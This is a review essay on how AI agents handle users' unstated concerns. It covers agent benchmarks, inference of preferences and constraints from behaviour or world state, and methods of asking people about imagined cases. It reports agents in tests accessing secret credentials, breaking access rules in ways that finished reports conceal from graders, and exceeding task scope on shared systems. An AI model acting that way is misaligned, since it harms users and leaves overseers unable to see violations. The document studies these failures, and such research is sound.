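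The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 99 of the 205 scenarios (48.3%). It met 73% of the requirements in an average scenario, so it often met most of them but missed something. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5% overall, but did better than any other model on scenarios with a risk of catastrophic loss, passing 50%. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5 passed 44.9%, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 passed 20.5% and 33.7%. Letting models reason for longer raised the pass rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

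Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which an agent met only some of the requirements even though it could have found out what it needed. Some agents acted without checking for problems such as calendar clashes. Others turned on the main feature but missed a setting it relied on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. These mistakes don't suggest that the models misunderstood what people value, because an agent that fails to check the calendar may still be able to explain why the user wouldn't want to miss an appointment.

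Sirdeshmukh and Wetter revised their scenarios to make them harder, then kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The 48.3% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents respect unstated wishes in everyday use. A large set of easy errands would have produced much higher scores. Because at least one leading model at the time passed each scenario, the failures also don't show a limit on what such systems can work out.

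The agents also couldn't ask questions. That is realistic for a task that runs in the background, but a human assistant with any doubt about the email thread would have asked. The grader was another version of GPT-5.2, closely related to the top-scoring model, although it mostly had to check concrete settings. Both authors work at Labelbox, which sells training data and has a commercial interest in finding things models can't yet do. All the models date from 2025.

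### When the rules disappear from the instructions

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, in each of four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and passes the results back. The agents worked on 48 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or setting permissions on a shared folder. Each task had one version with full instructions and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either vague or missing. Each agent attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. The researchers always scored the agents against the original constraints, whether or not the agents had seen them.

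| What the instructions lacked | Runs that completed the task | Runs that respected the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| A stated goal | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| Clear constraints (vague wording) | 72.3% | 46.6% |
| Any stated constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% |

When the constraints were left unstated, the agents finished slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but every run that finished a task also broke a constraint. This result is dramatic but easy to overinterpret.

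In the scheduling task, the full instructions forbid the agent to open protected profiles or validation packets, and the packet's description warns that it exposes credentials and isn't needed. The version without constraints drops both warnings and tells the agent to use any validation material "that appears useful" before finishing. An agent that then opens the packet is following instructions that give it no way to infer the packet is off limits, and a conscientious temporary worker might well do the same. The fall to 4.7% shows how much the agents' good behaviour depended on the warnings. It is much weaker evidence that they ignore what they can tell a user would mind.

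The version with vague constraints is a fairer test because it gives a careful worker some reason to hesitate. The agent reads an instruction not to retrieve clearly secret material, but the tool descriptions present the profile and the packet as part of completing the submission. Across all the tasks, agents respected the constraints in slightly under half of these runs. Even in this version, though, the descriptions in the scheduling task steered agents toward the wrong choice.

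When the instructions stated the constraints clearly, agents respected them almost every time. Users can therefore usually get agents to respect a limit by writing it down, but this helps little with tacit concerns, because users have to think of them first.

The finished work may not reveal a violation either. In one task, agents had to write a report from a website's access logs. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced the same report in all twelve runs, across two harnesses and two versions of the instructions, but it broke the access rules in five of them. In some of those five, it opened secret material that the report didn't need. A reward model trained only on comparisons of these reports would therefore learn nothing about the rule.

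Skill with full instructions also didn't carry over to incomplete ones. The two OpenAI models did best with full instructions but came fourth and fifth of the five in Huang and colleagues' average over the six incomplete versions. That average slightly penalizes cautious agents, because a run that stops to ask a question usually counts as unfinished. But the models ranked in the same order when the researchers estimated the results with every question fully answered.

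### What makes an agent stop and ask

Agents can make up for missing instructions by asking about them. In tests by Huang and colleagues, agents asked a question in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, 15.6% when context was missing, and 4.9% when the constraints were missing. An agent notices a missing goal because it has nothing to do without one, but if only a constraint is missing, it still has a clear task and working tools and can finish without any sign of the gap. So when a user doesn't think to state a limit, nothing prompts the agent to ask about it.

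Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions agents did ask would have raised the share of runs that finished the task within the constraints from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. Even 3.2% may be too high, because the estimate does not account for constraints the agent had broken before it asked.

Ji and colleagues found a similar pattern among coding agents that maintained computer systems. They wrote 69 tasks, such as deleting an old code branch or silencing an alert, and worded each one in 32 ways. The prompts differed in how clearly they stated the action, how clearly they identified the target, and how far the damage from a mistake would spread (the "blast radius"). Some described a small development system and others a live system that many people shared. The actual system and tools stayed the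 same, so any consistent change in an agent's behaviour came from the wording.

The agents acted on the wrong thing, or did more than the task required, in 27% to 46% of all runs, depending on the model and harness. Among only the runs in which they acted, the range was 56% to 68%. How clearly the prompt identified the target mattered most. When the prompt named a unique target, the agents did the right thing and nothing more in 68% of the runs in which they acted. When it used a phrase such as "the old one" and several candidates fitted, that figure was only 9%. Agents that acted in these cases usually picked a plausible candidate without checking.

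The agents asked more questions as the target became less clear, but the stakes made little difference. They acted in 65.5% of runs on the small system and 64.0% on the shared one, and outright refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1%. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of two branches the user means, whereas a high-stakes setting signals danger without pointing to any particular missing fact. If this is right, agents will rarely ask about tacit concerns, because an unstated concern doesn't look like a gap in the instructions.

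The result about stakes needs careful interpretation because the averages combine clear and unclear requests. When a user clearly names both the action and the target on a live system, the agent usually should go ahead, so some of the apparent indifference to danger may just be agents following clear instructions. The worrying case is an agent that guesses between two live databases as readily as between two test files. Most of the study's agents also ran on fairly small models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them acted without anyone confirming each step.

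Asking users to confirm an agent's actions might help less than one would hope. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests are presumably harmless, but people who approve nearly everything may stop reading closely.

Some tasks made it hard to stay within bounds. When the job was to change a single object, such as a draft release, agents exceeded its scope in 14% to 38% of runs, depending on the type of work. They did so in 60% of runs for jobs that involved deploying software and directing traffic, and in 77% for jobs on shared infrastructure such as alerts and capacity. A setting there may control many services, so an agent that changes it for one service also changes it for the rest. The people affected aren't part of the conversation and can't add constraints of their own.

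The harness also affects how often an agent asks questions. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in the company's own harness and in 10.5% in another. When Huang and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Pro without stating constraints, it asked in about a quarter of its runs in one harness and never in another. The model was the same in both, so a difference that large has to come from the surrounding software. Ji and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on whether the harness includes a ready-made tool for asking the user questions. If so, developers may be able to improve behaviour considerably without teaching a model anything new about human values.

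### What a scoring list can measure

None of these three studies tested whether a model would cause a particular consequence after saying that the user would mind it. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether an agent didn't know the user would mind, knew but didn't check for the consequence, or checked and went ahead anyway. A simple test would be to ask the office assistant whether people want to keep files that have no other copy, and later give it a full disk to clear. If it answers yes and then deletes the files without checking for backups, it doesn't need more information about human values. Missing knowledge probably explains few of the failures on ordinary errands, since a current model could state most of the requirements if asked.

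All three studies also depend on a list of requirements that somebody wrote in advance. Nearly all of them are unstated constraints, because a small task on a simulated phone or server can test those. Such a task doesn't threaten the continued existence of other people or present a choice that nobody has faced before. Once a list exists, developers can train on it, and a higher score may then mean only that models have learned the listed constraints.

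Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that their scenarios reflect their own perspective and may not fit users of other ages or cultures. To keep the scoring fair, they had two experts check that users would generally share each expectation, and kept only the scenarios that everyone accepted. This was reasonable, but it excludes concerns that only some people hold and concerns that the reviewers would have recognised only after losing something.

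## Can tacit concerns be inferred from what people do and maintain?

A visitor who sees an unbroken vase in a narrow hallway can guess that the people who live there have been stepping around it. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Rohin Shah and colleagues turn this kind of guess into an algorithm. They reason that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves, so a robot can learn what they want from the state of a room. The method is attractive for tacit concerns because nobody has to state them, compare two answers or list requirements in advance.

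### Working backwards from a room

In their main example, Alice sends a household robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the direct route. The robot sees the room once, as she left it. It has a model of how actions change the room, and it knows where Alice started and how many steps she has taken. The researchers give it a list of features, such as the number of broken vases and whether someone is standing on a carpet. Alice's reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the robot has to work out the weights.

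The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and predicts how Alice would have behaved if the guess were right. It models her as tending to choose well but making mistakes. The probability of each action is proportional to e^Q, where Q is roughly the total reward she can expect from taking it. With only two actions, this is the same formula used to predict raters' choices from reward-model scores.

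Next, the algorithm considers every sequence of steps that could have left the room as the robot finds it. Adding up their probabilities shows how likely the present room is under the guessed weights:

P(room now | weights) = sum of P(past | weights) over all pasts that end in this room

The algorithm then changes the weights to make the present room more likely. For each possible past, it calculates which change would make that past more probable, then averages these changes, giving more influence to pasts that better fit the room and the current weights. It repeats this with the new weights. If Alice didn't mind breaking vases, many of her likely routes would have left pieces on the floor, so a penalty on broken vases makes an intact vase more likely. The weight on carpets affects the likelihood of the room much less, because walking over a carpet leaves no trace.

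Finally, the robot adds the inferred reward to the task it was given:

total reward = inferred reward + λ × stated task

Shah and colleagues had to tune λ, which sets the weight of the task relative to the inferred reward. The two tend to conflict, since the inferred reward usually favours leaving the room as it is, while Alice gives the robot a task because she wants something to change.

### What the robot worked out

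Shah and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, one of which had two versions of the task. They compared it with a robot that followed only the stated task, and with two penalties on side effects, one for any change in the room's features and one for making situations harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing.

| Test | Task alone | Penalty on any change | Penalty on lost options | Inference from the room |
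|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase near Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple picking | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, task mentions the train | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, task omits the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

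The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. A robot that penalises every change breaks the train at once, because a broken train stays in the same place. The inference method puts a negative weight on breaking the train and no weight on the train's position, which doesn't help to explain the room's state.

In the apple test, a robot with no stated task finds two apples in a basket that started out empty. It infers that Alice wants apples picked and picks more. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, since a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice set.

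The battery example tests whether the robot can tell that some changes are welcome. The train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. Alice began with two spare batteries and now has one, and the train is still going. The robot infers that she wants the train to run, so it delivers the remaining battery even when the task doesn't mention the train. But it also infers that she dislikes having spare batteries, because that would explain the missing battery about as well. This mistake does no harm here, but in another room it could give the robot a reason to throw batteries away.

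Shah and colleagues designed these worlds to show what the method can and can't do, so the table doesn't indicate how often it would work in a real house.

### The vase Alice never passed

In the last test, the vase stands far from Alice's shortest route but directly on the robot's. The inference method gives broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walks through it. Both side-effect penalties protect the vase because they don't depend on where Alice walked.

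Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a probability, explains the failure. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether Alice cares about the vase. If she cares, she avoids it on any route, and it stays intact with probability 0.99, allowing for accidents. If she doesn't care, she picks at random among five equally quick routes. When four of them go through the vase, it survives with probability 0.2. After seeing it intact, the robot should put the probability that she cares at

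0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83

Now move the vase to a corner that none of her routes goes near. It survives with probability 0.99 whether or not she cares, and the calculation becomes

0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.5

Watching for longer helps only in the first case. If Alice makes a new choice each day and the vase is still intact after three days, the probability that she cares rises to 0.99. For the vase in the corner, the probability stays at 0.5 even if the vase survives for a thousand days.

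A probability of 0.5 doesn't justify breaking someone's vase. The robot breaks it because the algorithm outputs a single best estimate for each weight, and without evidence that estimate stays near its starting point of zero. The robot then acts as though it had learned that Alice doesn't mind. Shah and colleagues also describe a slower, noisier version that keeps a range of plausible weights, and suggest that a robot could use it to identify uncertain features and ask Alice about them.

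### When the starting point is unknown

A real robot would rarely have information about where Alice started. When Shah and colleagues instead treated every starting position as equally likely, the robot avoided the far-away vase. The possible starting positions included the purple door, and the quickest route from there to Alice's destination went through the vase, so the fact that it was intact was evidence that she cared about it.

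The same change weakened the evidence about the vase near her route, because many possible starting points would not have taken her near it. If half of the possible starting points put each vase at risk, a vase Alice doesn't care about survives with probability 0.595, the average of 0.2 and 0.99. The probability that she cares is then 0.62 for either vase. When the robot knew where she started, it was 0.83 for the vase near her route and 0.5 for the other.

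Shah and colleagues conclude that uncertainty can improve the results by making the robot consider a wider range of pasts. It did in this test, but Alice hadn't done anything to protect the far-away vase. If the robot later found out where she really started, the probability would fall back to 0.5 and the vase would be in danger again.

The robot may also be wrong about how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little, because one or two steps could serve many purposes. Assuming too long a time interferes less with learning what to avoid, since a vase that survives longer is stronger evidence that Alice avoids breaking it. But it can mislead the robot about what Alice wants done. Someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps would seem not to want apples very much.

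### Concerns that people work to satisfy

As the vases show, this method can detect a tacit concern only when people have to do something to keep it satisfied, even if that is just taking a slightly longer route. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People need it, but they didn't put it there, so a robot that explains the world by what people have done would not infer that they want it.

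Tacit concerns of the same kind can fall on either side of this division. Breathable air is a background condition, but a family that installs a carbon monoxide alarm has paid to protect the air in its home. A robot that finds the alarm could infer that the family cares about that air, although it would learn nothing about their concern for the air outdoors. Similarly, the nightly backups in the office example hid the concern for files from anyone comparing deletions, but somebody set up the backups and pays for them. An assistant that asked why they exist could infer that the company wants to keep its files.

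Inferring what people care about from what they maintain can mislead an assistant working at a firm that has no backups. If 30% of firms that care about their files lack backups, and 60% of firms that don't care lack them, then finding none lowers the probability that the firm cares from one half to one third. The assistant would then be less careful, even though its mistakes couldn't be undone without backups. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) mentions a similar difficulty with a messy room, whose owner, Bob, may want it tidy but be too busy to clean it.

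They also point out that the method assumes one person shaped the whole environment. In a shared building, the landlord may have installed the fire doors that the law requires. A robot that attributes those doors to a tenant infers her concern for fire safety from something she didn't do. If it correctly attributes them to the landlord, the doors give it no evidence about what the tenant cares about.

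Simulating the past can't reveal concerns about unprecedented options, because every simulated past consists of actions that were available at the time. No parent has ever had to protect a child from a procedure that removes boredom, so the state of a family's home can't show whether the parents would want to.

*RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020) suggests that a learning system also picks up more about people's wishes when they act on them. In its experiment, an agent collected apples, and a simulated human who became angry took some back. Wichers used the agent's internal activity to predict whether the human was content. The predictions scored 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the human's anger had no consequences for the agent, the score was 0.79, about the same as predicting from a picture of the scene. Such an agent may therefore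 have difficulty learning about people who mind something but do nothing about it.

### Beyond small grids

The original algorithm needed a model of how the world works and a ready-made list of features, and it had to go through every possible past. Lindner and colleagues removed some of these requirements in a version called Deep RLSP. It learns its features from examples of the environment and trains neural networks to predict what someone probably did just before a given moment and what the world looked like then. This lets it sample likely pasts by stepping backwards, though it still needs a simulator.

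After going backwards, the algorithm runs forwards from the earlier states it reached, using its current estimate of what Alice wants. If the estimate is that she likes broken vases, the backward runs contain an intact vase and the forward runs break it. The algorithm then lowers the reward for broken vases until the two sets of runs agree.

Lindner and colleagues tested the approach mainly on simulated bodies. From a single moment in which a running figure balanced on its front leg, their system learned to balance fairly well, although it sometimes fell over. From ten moments of a figure running forwards, it earned about half as much reward as a system trained on the true goal. At running backwards, it earned 59% of the trained system's reward, while a much simpler method, which only tried to keep the figure's features close to those it had observed, earned 96%. The simpler method failed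 to learn to balance, however.

These results show that one moment can contain a lot of information about a skill, but they provide little evidence about tacit concerns. Lindner and colleagues suggest using Deep RLSP to avoid side effects, but their experiments with simulated bodies didn't test this. When they returned to the rooms with vases, they went back to the hand-made features, because self-supervised learning had no way to identify a particular square as a door. With those features, Deep RLSP worked wherever the original RLSP had. The backward models were also hard to train, and in the balancing tests the system simulated at most ten steps of the past, while people often maintain things over years.

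Learned features may also leave out background conditions, because the system learns its features by compressing and reconstructing examples of its surroundings, and it needs no information to reconstruct something that never changes.

### Forbidden or never useful?

Robotics researchers study a closely related problem called inverse constraint learning. They assume they know a person's goal, such as reaching a door quickly, and use her behaviour to infer what she treats as forbidden. If she could have taken a shortcut and didn't, something probably ruled it out. This could be useful for unstated constraints, because the person only has to do the task.

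Scobee and Sastry (2019) quantify this reasoning in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They first predict how likely people would be to take each route if nothing were forbidden, giving better routes higher probability. Forbidding something removes some routes and makes the rest more probable. If the removed routes had a total predicted probability of m, and none of the N observed routes is among them, the constraint makes the observations (1/(1 − m))^N times as likely.

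If half of the predicted routes use a shortcut and ten people all avoid it, their behaviour is 1,024 times as likely under a ban on the shortcut as without one. But if only one predicted route in 10,000 includes an awkward move, a ban on that move makes the behaviour of ten people who avoid it just 1.001 times as likely. The method can therefore identify a forbidden action only when it would have been useful, because people rarely take a useless action even when it is permitted.

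This happened in Scobee and Sastry's own test, where simulated travellers crossed a grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. One rule forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. The method found other rules but missed this one, because travellers making that journey would rarely move that way even without the rule.

Inferring constraints from behavior can also produce too many of them. If the method may forbid any combination of actions and places, the constraints that best explain the data will always forbid everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time and stopping when the next explains too little. They tested this on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method detected the obstacle, though not every square of it, and also marked three squares that weren't part of it. A lower stopping threshold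 would have found more of the obstacle but risked more false alarms.

Other methods make a similar choice. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many combinations of goals and constraints can account for the same behaviour. Someone who always walks around a lawn may think she isn't allowed on the grass, or may enjoy the longer walk. Researchers therefore usually assume they know the person's goal and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains what she did. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes penalising larger sets as one way to do this. Preferring fewer constraints is sensible for a robot that has to act, but it treats whatever the evidence doesn't settle as permitted, including most tacit concerns.

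Newer methods use neural networks but keep the same logic. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains a system to seek reward, then looks for the constraint that best separates the situations the system enters from those an expert enters. Situations that neither enters don't affect the result. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) try to balance caution against behaviour that earns reward but may include unsafe steps.

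In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) consider small changes to an expert's safe behaviour. They treat a change as probably forbidden if a learned model predicts that it would have earned more reward. If the expert earned as much reward as the rules allowed, and the model's predictions are right, any change that earns more must break a rule.

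This worked well in simulation. In four mazes, the forbidden areas it inferred overlapped the true ones by 71% on average, compared with 43% for an earlier method that also learned from behaviour that might break the rules. On five simulated robot tasks, it reduced violations by 35% to 97% relative to that earlier method. But it never counts an action as a forbidden example if the action would have earned the expert nothing extra, however strongly she would object to it. The method also needs to know the reward, and it can mistake a shortcut that a person merely overlooked for a forbidden one.

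### Constraints learned from someone else's limits

When people clearly avoid a place, their behaviour may show only where its edge is. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) proves that safe demonstrations can establish with certainty only the outermost layer of a forbidden region, no deeper than one step. For example, someone who walks around a minefield shows that she won't cross its edge, but her route provides no separate evidence about the middle, because she would have to cross the edge to get there.

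One small example used a grid of 25 squares with a hidden U-shaped forbidden area, one of about 33.6 million possible forbidden areas. Four safe routes narrowed the possibilities to 256, and only three remained after accounting for the shorter routes the traveller had passed up. No further journey could distinguish between those three, because no shorter route passed through just one of the two squares still in doubt.

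This hardly matters for another walker, who also can't reach the middle without crossing the edge. But a drone could land in the middle directly, and a constraint that covered only the edge wouldn't stop it.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, find that a learned constraint also depends on what the demonstrator could do. In their example, a driver steers through a forest without hitting any trees. At best, a system that learns from her identifies the positions and speeds that would make a crash unavoidable in her car, rather than the positions of the trees. Those positions and speeds depend on her brakes and steering as well as on the trees, so Qadri and colleagues warn against simply transferring the constraint to a different vehicle. A lorry with weaker brakes could obey the constraint learned from the car and still be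 unable to stop in time.

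## Can questions about imagined cases bring tacit concerns out?

The robot in the last section could not learn from Alice's routes whether she cared about the vase in the corner, but she could have told it in a few seconds. Asking her puts nothing at risk, and she can answer even if she has never done anything to protect the vase. But someone has to think to ask about the vase, and when a case is much stranger than this one, her answer may be little better than a guess.

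### Making trouble on purpose

In the 1960s, the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel looked for the assumptions behind everyday life by having his students violate them. Sociologists now call these breaching experiments. Some students asked acquaintances to explain remarks that needed no explanation. When one woman mentioned that she had had a flat tyre, the student asked what she meant. She looked stunned, then called it a crazy question. Other students behaved like lodgers in their own homes for up to an hour, being polite and formal and speaking only when spoken to. Most of the families were baffled, and some became angry. Parents asked whether the student was ill or had lost a job.

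No parent would have thought to ask a child not to act like a lodger. The exercise exposed that expectation within minutes, and the families reacted to a real event instead of having to imagine how they would feel. Breaching is therefore a good way to find unstated constraints. Developers could try something similar by letting an assistant misbehave in a copy of an office's computer system and noting which changes the staff object to.

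Surprise isn't always a sign of concern, however. Garfinkel also had students offer less than the marked price in shops. Many dreaded it, but some were surprised to find that they could get a discount, and planned to keep bargaining. They had taken fixed prices for granted without caring about them. Breaches also have to be small and easy to undo. Researchers can't remove breathable air to find out how much people value it, so the method misses most background conditions. It also can't be used on unprecedented options, because they have no routine to disturb.

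### Too many questions

An imagined breach harms nobody, so a robot can ask about as many as its owner has patience for. Suppose it has a list of 1,000 features of a house, and Alice needs a minute to answer each question. Asking whether it may change each feature would take about 17 hours. But some changes are harmful only in combination. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) mention a house where interior doors may stay open as long as the outside doors are shut. The list contains 499,500 pairs of features and more than 166 million groups of three. Asking about the pairs alone would take about four years of full-time work.

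Bundling the questions reduces their number but still leaves Alice with many features to consider. If she cares about exactly one of the 1,000 features, the robot can find it in about ten questions by asking whether she would mind a change to any of the first 500, then repeatedly halving the group that contains it. But to answer the first question, she has to read through 500 features and notice whether any of them matters to her.

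In Zhang and colleagues' method, the robot asks the user only about features it has some reason to change. It sorts features into those it may change, those it may not, and those it is unsure about, and it leaves the last group alone until the user gives permission. In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch, and the quickest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. If the carpet is off limits, the next best plans, in order, are to move a box and open a door, to move a different box and open the same door, and to walk around the boxes to that door. None of these plans involves a third box or another door. The robot would never change them, whatever else the user allowed, so it doesn't need to ask about them.

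The remaining features may still be too many to ask a busy user about, so the robot picks a few by minimax regret. For each question it could ask, it calculates how much better it could have done by asking about a different set of the same number of features, assuming the user would allow whatever makes this gap largest. It then asks the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose the robot has a safe but slow route. Crossing the carpet would save 10 minutes, opening a door 8, and moving a box 3, and it can ask about only one of them.

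| Robot asks about | Worst case | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| The carpet | Alice would allow only the door | 8 minutes |
| The door | Alice would allow only the carpet | 10 minutes |
| The box | Alice would allow only the carpet | 10 minutes |

The robot asks about the carpet. If it could ask about two features, it would choose the carpet and the door, and its worst-case regret would fall to 3 minutes.

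In 1,500 trials on small simulated grids with ten carpets, the method found questions as good as an exhaustive search did, in less time. Its advantage over a simpler method was largest when many carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about only a few. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by the same authors, covers a robot that starts without knowing a safe plan. The robot tries to ask about as few features as possible before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

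Regret here measures lost time, not how upset Alice would be. That makes sense because the robot doesn't touch a listed feature without permission. The methods in the last section that infer rules from behaviour can't detect a ban on something useless, but this robot doesn't need to, since it has no reason to do useless things. But a more capable robot may find a use for the third box, and then it has to work out again what to ask.

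The method protects only listed features. The robot neither asks about unlisted features nor avoids changing them. If its model of the house contains doors but no cat, it can ask permission to leave a door open, and Alice may agree because she assumes the robot will watch the cat. Zhang and colleagues warn that users may wrongly assume an agent has common sense about cats. The method is well suited to unstated constraints in a thoroughly described place. It could cover a background condition or an unprecedented option only if a designer had thought to list it, and few designers would list the existence of other people as a feature of a house.

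### Inventing the cases

People can also judge a whole imagined episode, so the designer doesn't have to ask about each feature by name. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that makes up such episodes. The system first acts at random in its training environment and learns to predict what follows from each action. It then uses those predictions to compose four kinds of imagined episode. A user labels each step good, unsafe or neutral, and the system trains several reward models on the labels. This continues until the user is satisfied with what the models predict.

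| Episode | What the label can do |
|---|---|
| The reward models disagree about it most | Settle the disagreement |
| It has the highest predicted reward | Expose a bad outcome that the models mistake for a good one |
| It has the lowest predicted reward | Confirm or correct the models' idea of danger |
| It is least like anything labelled so far | Cover new ground |

Imagined episodes with a high predicted reward are the most useful for finding omitted concerns. If an office assistant's reward model rewarded free space but did not penalize lost files, the system would compose an episode in which the assistant deletes a great many files, and the user could object before any real file was gone. Collecting new comparisons can also correct this mistake, as the third section described, but only after the assistant has started making it.

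Reddy and colleagues use the trolley problem to show why unusual cases are useful. A train is heading towards people, and the driver can divert it onto another track. Suppose that in every case seen so far, either one track was empty or the train's own track had fewer people on it. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible and someone who refuses on principle to send the train towards anyone would have agreed every time. To tell them apart, the system needs an imagined case in which the train is heading for several people and one person is on the other track. This is another example of Lessig's latent ambiguity, but the system can ask about it, unlike a judge, who can't consult the framers.

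In one test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. During training, it started near the goal and far from the trap. The researchers then moved its starting point next to the trap. Systems that could ask only about situations they had reached in training never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The system that generated its own cases learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap.

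The labels came from a program that had the right answers, so the experiment shows that the system chose good questions, but not that people could have answered them. It was also easy for the system to generate examples of the trap, because a position on the map is just two numbers. In another test, a system trained on the handwritten digits 5 to 9 had to recognise 0 to 4. It could generate useful examples of the missing digits because the researchers had trained its image generator on all ten. Nobody can train a system on examples of an option that has never existed, though the system may be able to assemble some from familiar parts.

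Reddy and colleagues also had to decide how realistic the episodes should be. Their system looks for the episode τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful the label would be, p is the probability the predictive model gives to the episode, and λ sets how much realism counts. With λ at 0, the episodes may make no sense to the person who has to label them. In a car-racing game, the system did best when it kept strictly to realistic episodes. In the navigation test, it had to be free to depart from them, because the trap was somewhere the agent hardly ever went in training. So the method can reach unstated constraints, and also background conditions if its model can represent their absence. But the setting that keeps questions easy to answer also keeps them away from unprecedented options.

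### Letting a language model ask

A language model's training text covers far more situations than any designer could list, so its questions may bring up features that the designer and the user both missed. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested this with 388 people. Of these, 241 spent up to five minutes answering questions from GPT-4, and the others wrote a description of their preferences or labelled examples. The topics were which online articles a person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to a set of new cases.

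The interviews led to better predictions than people's own descriptions in most comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three subjects, although the study was too small to rule out chance in the one about bread. People also tended to find interviews less demanding than writing. The questions could bring out distinctions that a short description might miss. One participant accepted stealing bread from a large corporation to feed a family, but objected to stealing it to get back at the corporation.

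People who wrote their own descriptions overestimated how much they had covered. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated their coverage of what they liked to read at 5.3 on average before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterward. On the topic of stealing bread, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". The cases these writers had missed were quite ordinary, so people probably overestimate their coverage of rarer matters by at least as much.

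It is less clear whether GPT-4 added features to the list that people then endorsed. Li and colleagues asked participants how much the chatbot had raised aspects they hadn't considered, and the ratings were higher for bread and email addresses than for articles. The better predictions suggest that at least some of the questions were about things that mattered to people. But nobody counted the new features or asked participants which ones they endorsed. A direct test would have people list what they care about, let a model add to the list, and ask them which additions they endorse. Including some additions that shouldn't matter would show how many endorsements came from people who agree with whatever they read.

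The interviews might also have created some of the preferences they recorded, a risk described in the second section. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing how often interviewees and people who had written descriptions said yes to each test case, and found no clear difference. This is reassuring, but a comparison of averages would miss changes of mind in opposite directions. Models newer than GPT-4 may ask better questions, but they may also be better at leading people towards particular answers.

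Interviews like these are mainly useful for finding unstated constraints and matters on which people differ. Li and colleagues chose subjects where opinions varied, because if everyone agrees, a model can predict the answer without asking. Entropy is one measure of how informative a yes-or-no answer is. It is 1 bit when people split evenly and about 0.08 bits when 99% of them say yes. Their test cases averaged 0.77 bits. Asking someone whether they want other people to go on existing would yield almost no information by this measure, so an interviewer trained to ask informative questions would skip it. Skipping it does no harm if the model already gives the concern proper weight, but otherwise the interview won't correct the model.

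### Putting a price on what nobody sells

Economists have been asking people about background conditions for much longer than AI researchers have. In 1967, the American economist John Krutilla pointed out that some people are glad wilderness exists even though they would hate to spend a night in it. Economists call the value these people place on wilderness existence value. It is almost impossible to observe in behaviour, because someone who never visits a place spends nothing on tickets or travel. Resources' *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill* suggests that people may want to preserve such places for future generations, or may feel responsible for them. To measure these values, economists developed contingent valuation, a kind of survey that describes a change and asks what people would pay to bring it about or prevent it.

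The method became famous after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska's Prince William Sound in March 1989. A team hired by the state, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992), reported to its attorney general in *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values*. ("Passive use" is another name for value that doesn't depend on visiting or using a place.) Interviewers described the spill to a national sample of households and presented a plan that would use escort ships to prevent another one. They then asked whether the household would vote for the plan if it raised their taxes by a stated amount. The amount varied between households, and the researchers used the share voting yes at each amount to estimate what the public would pay.

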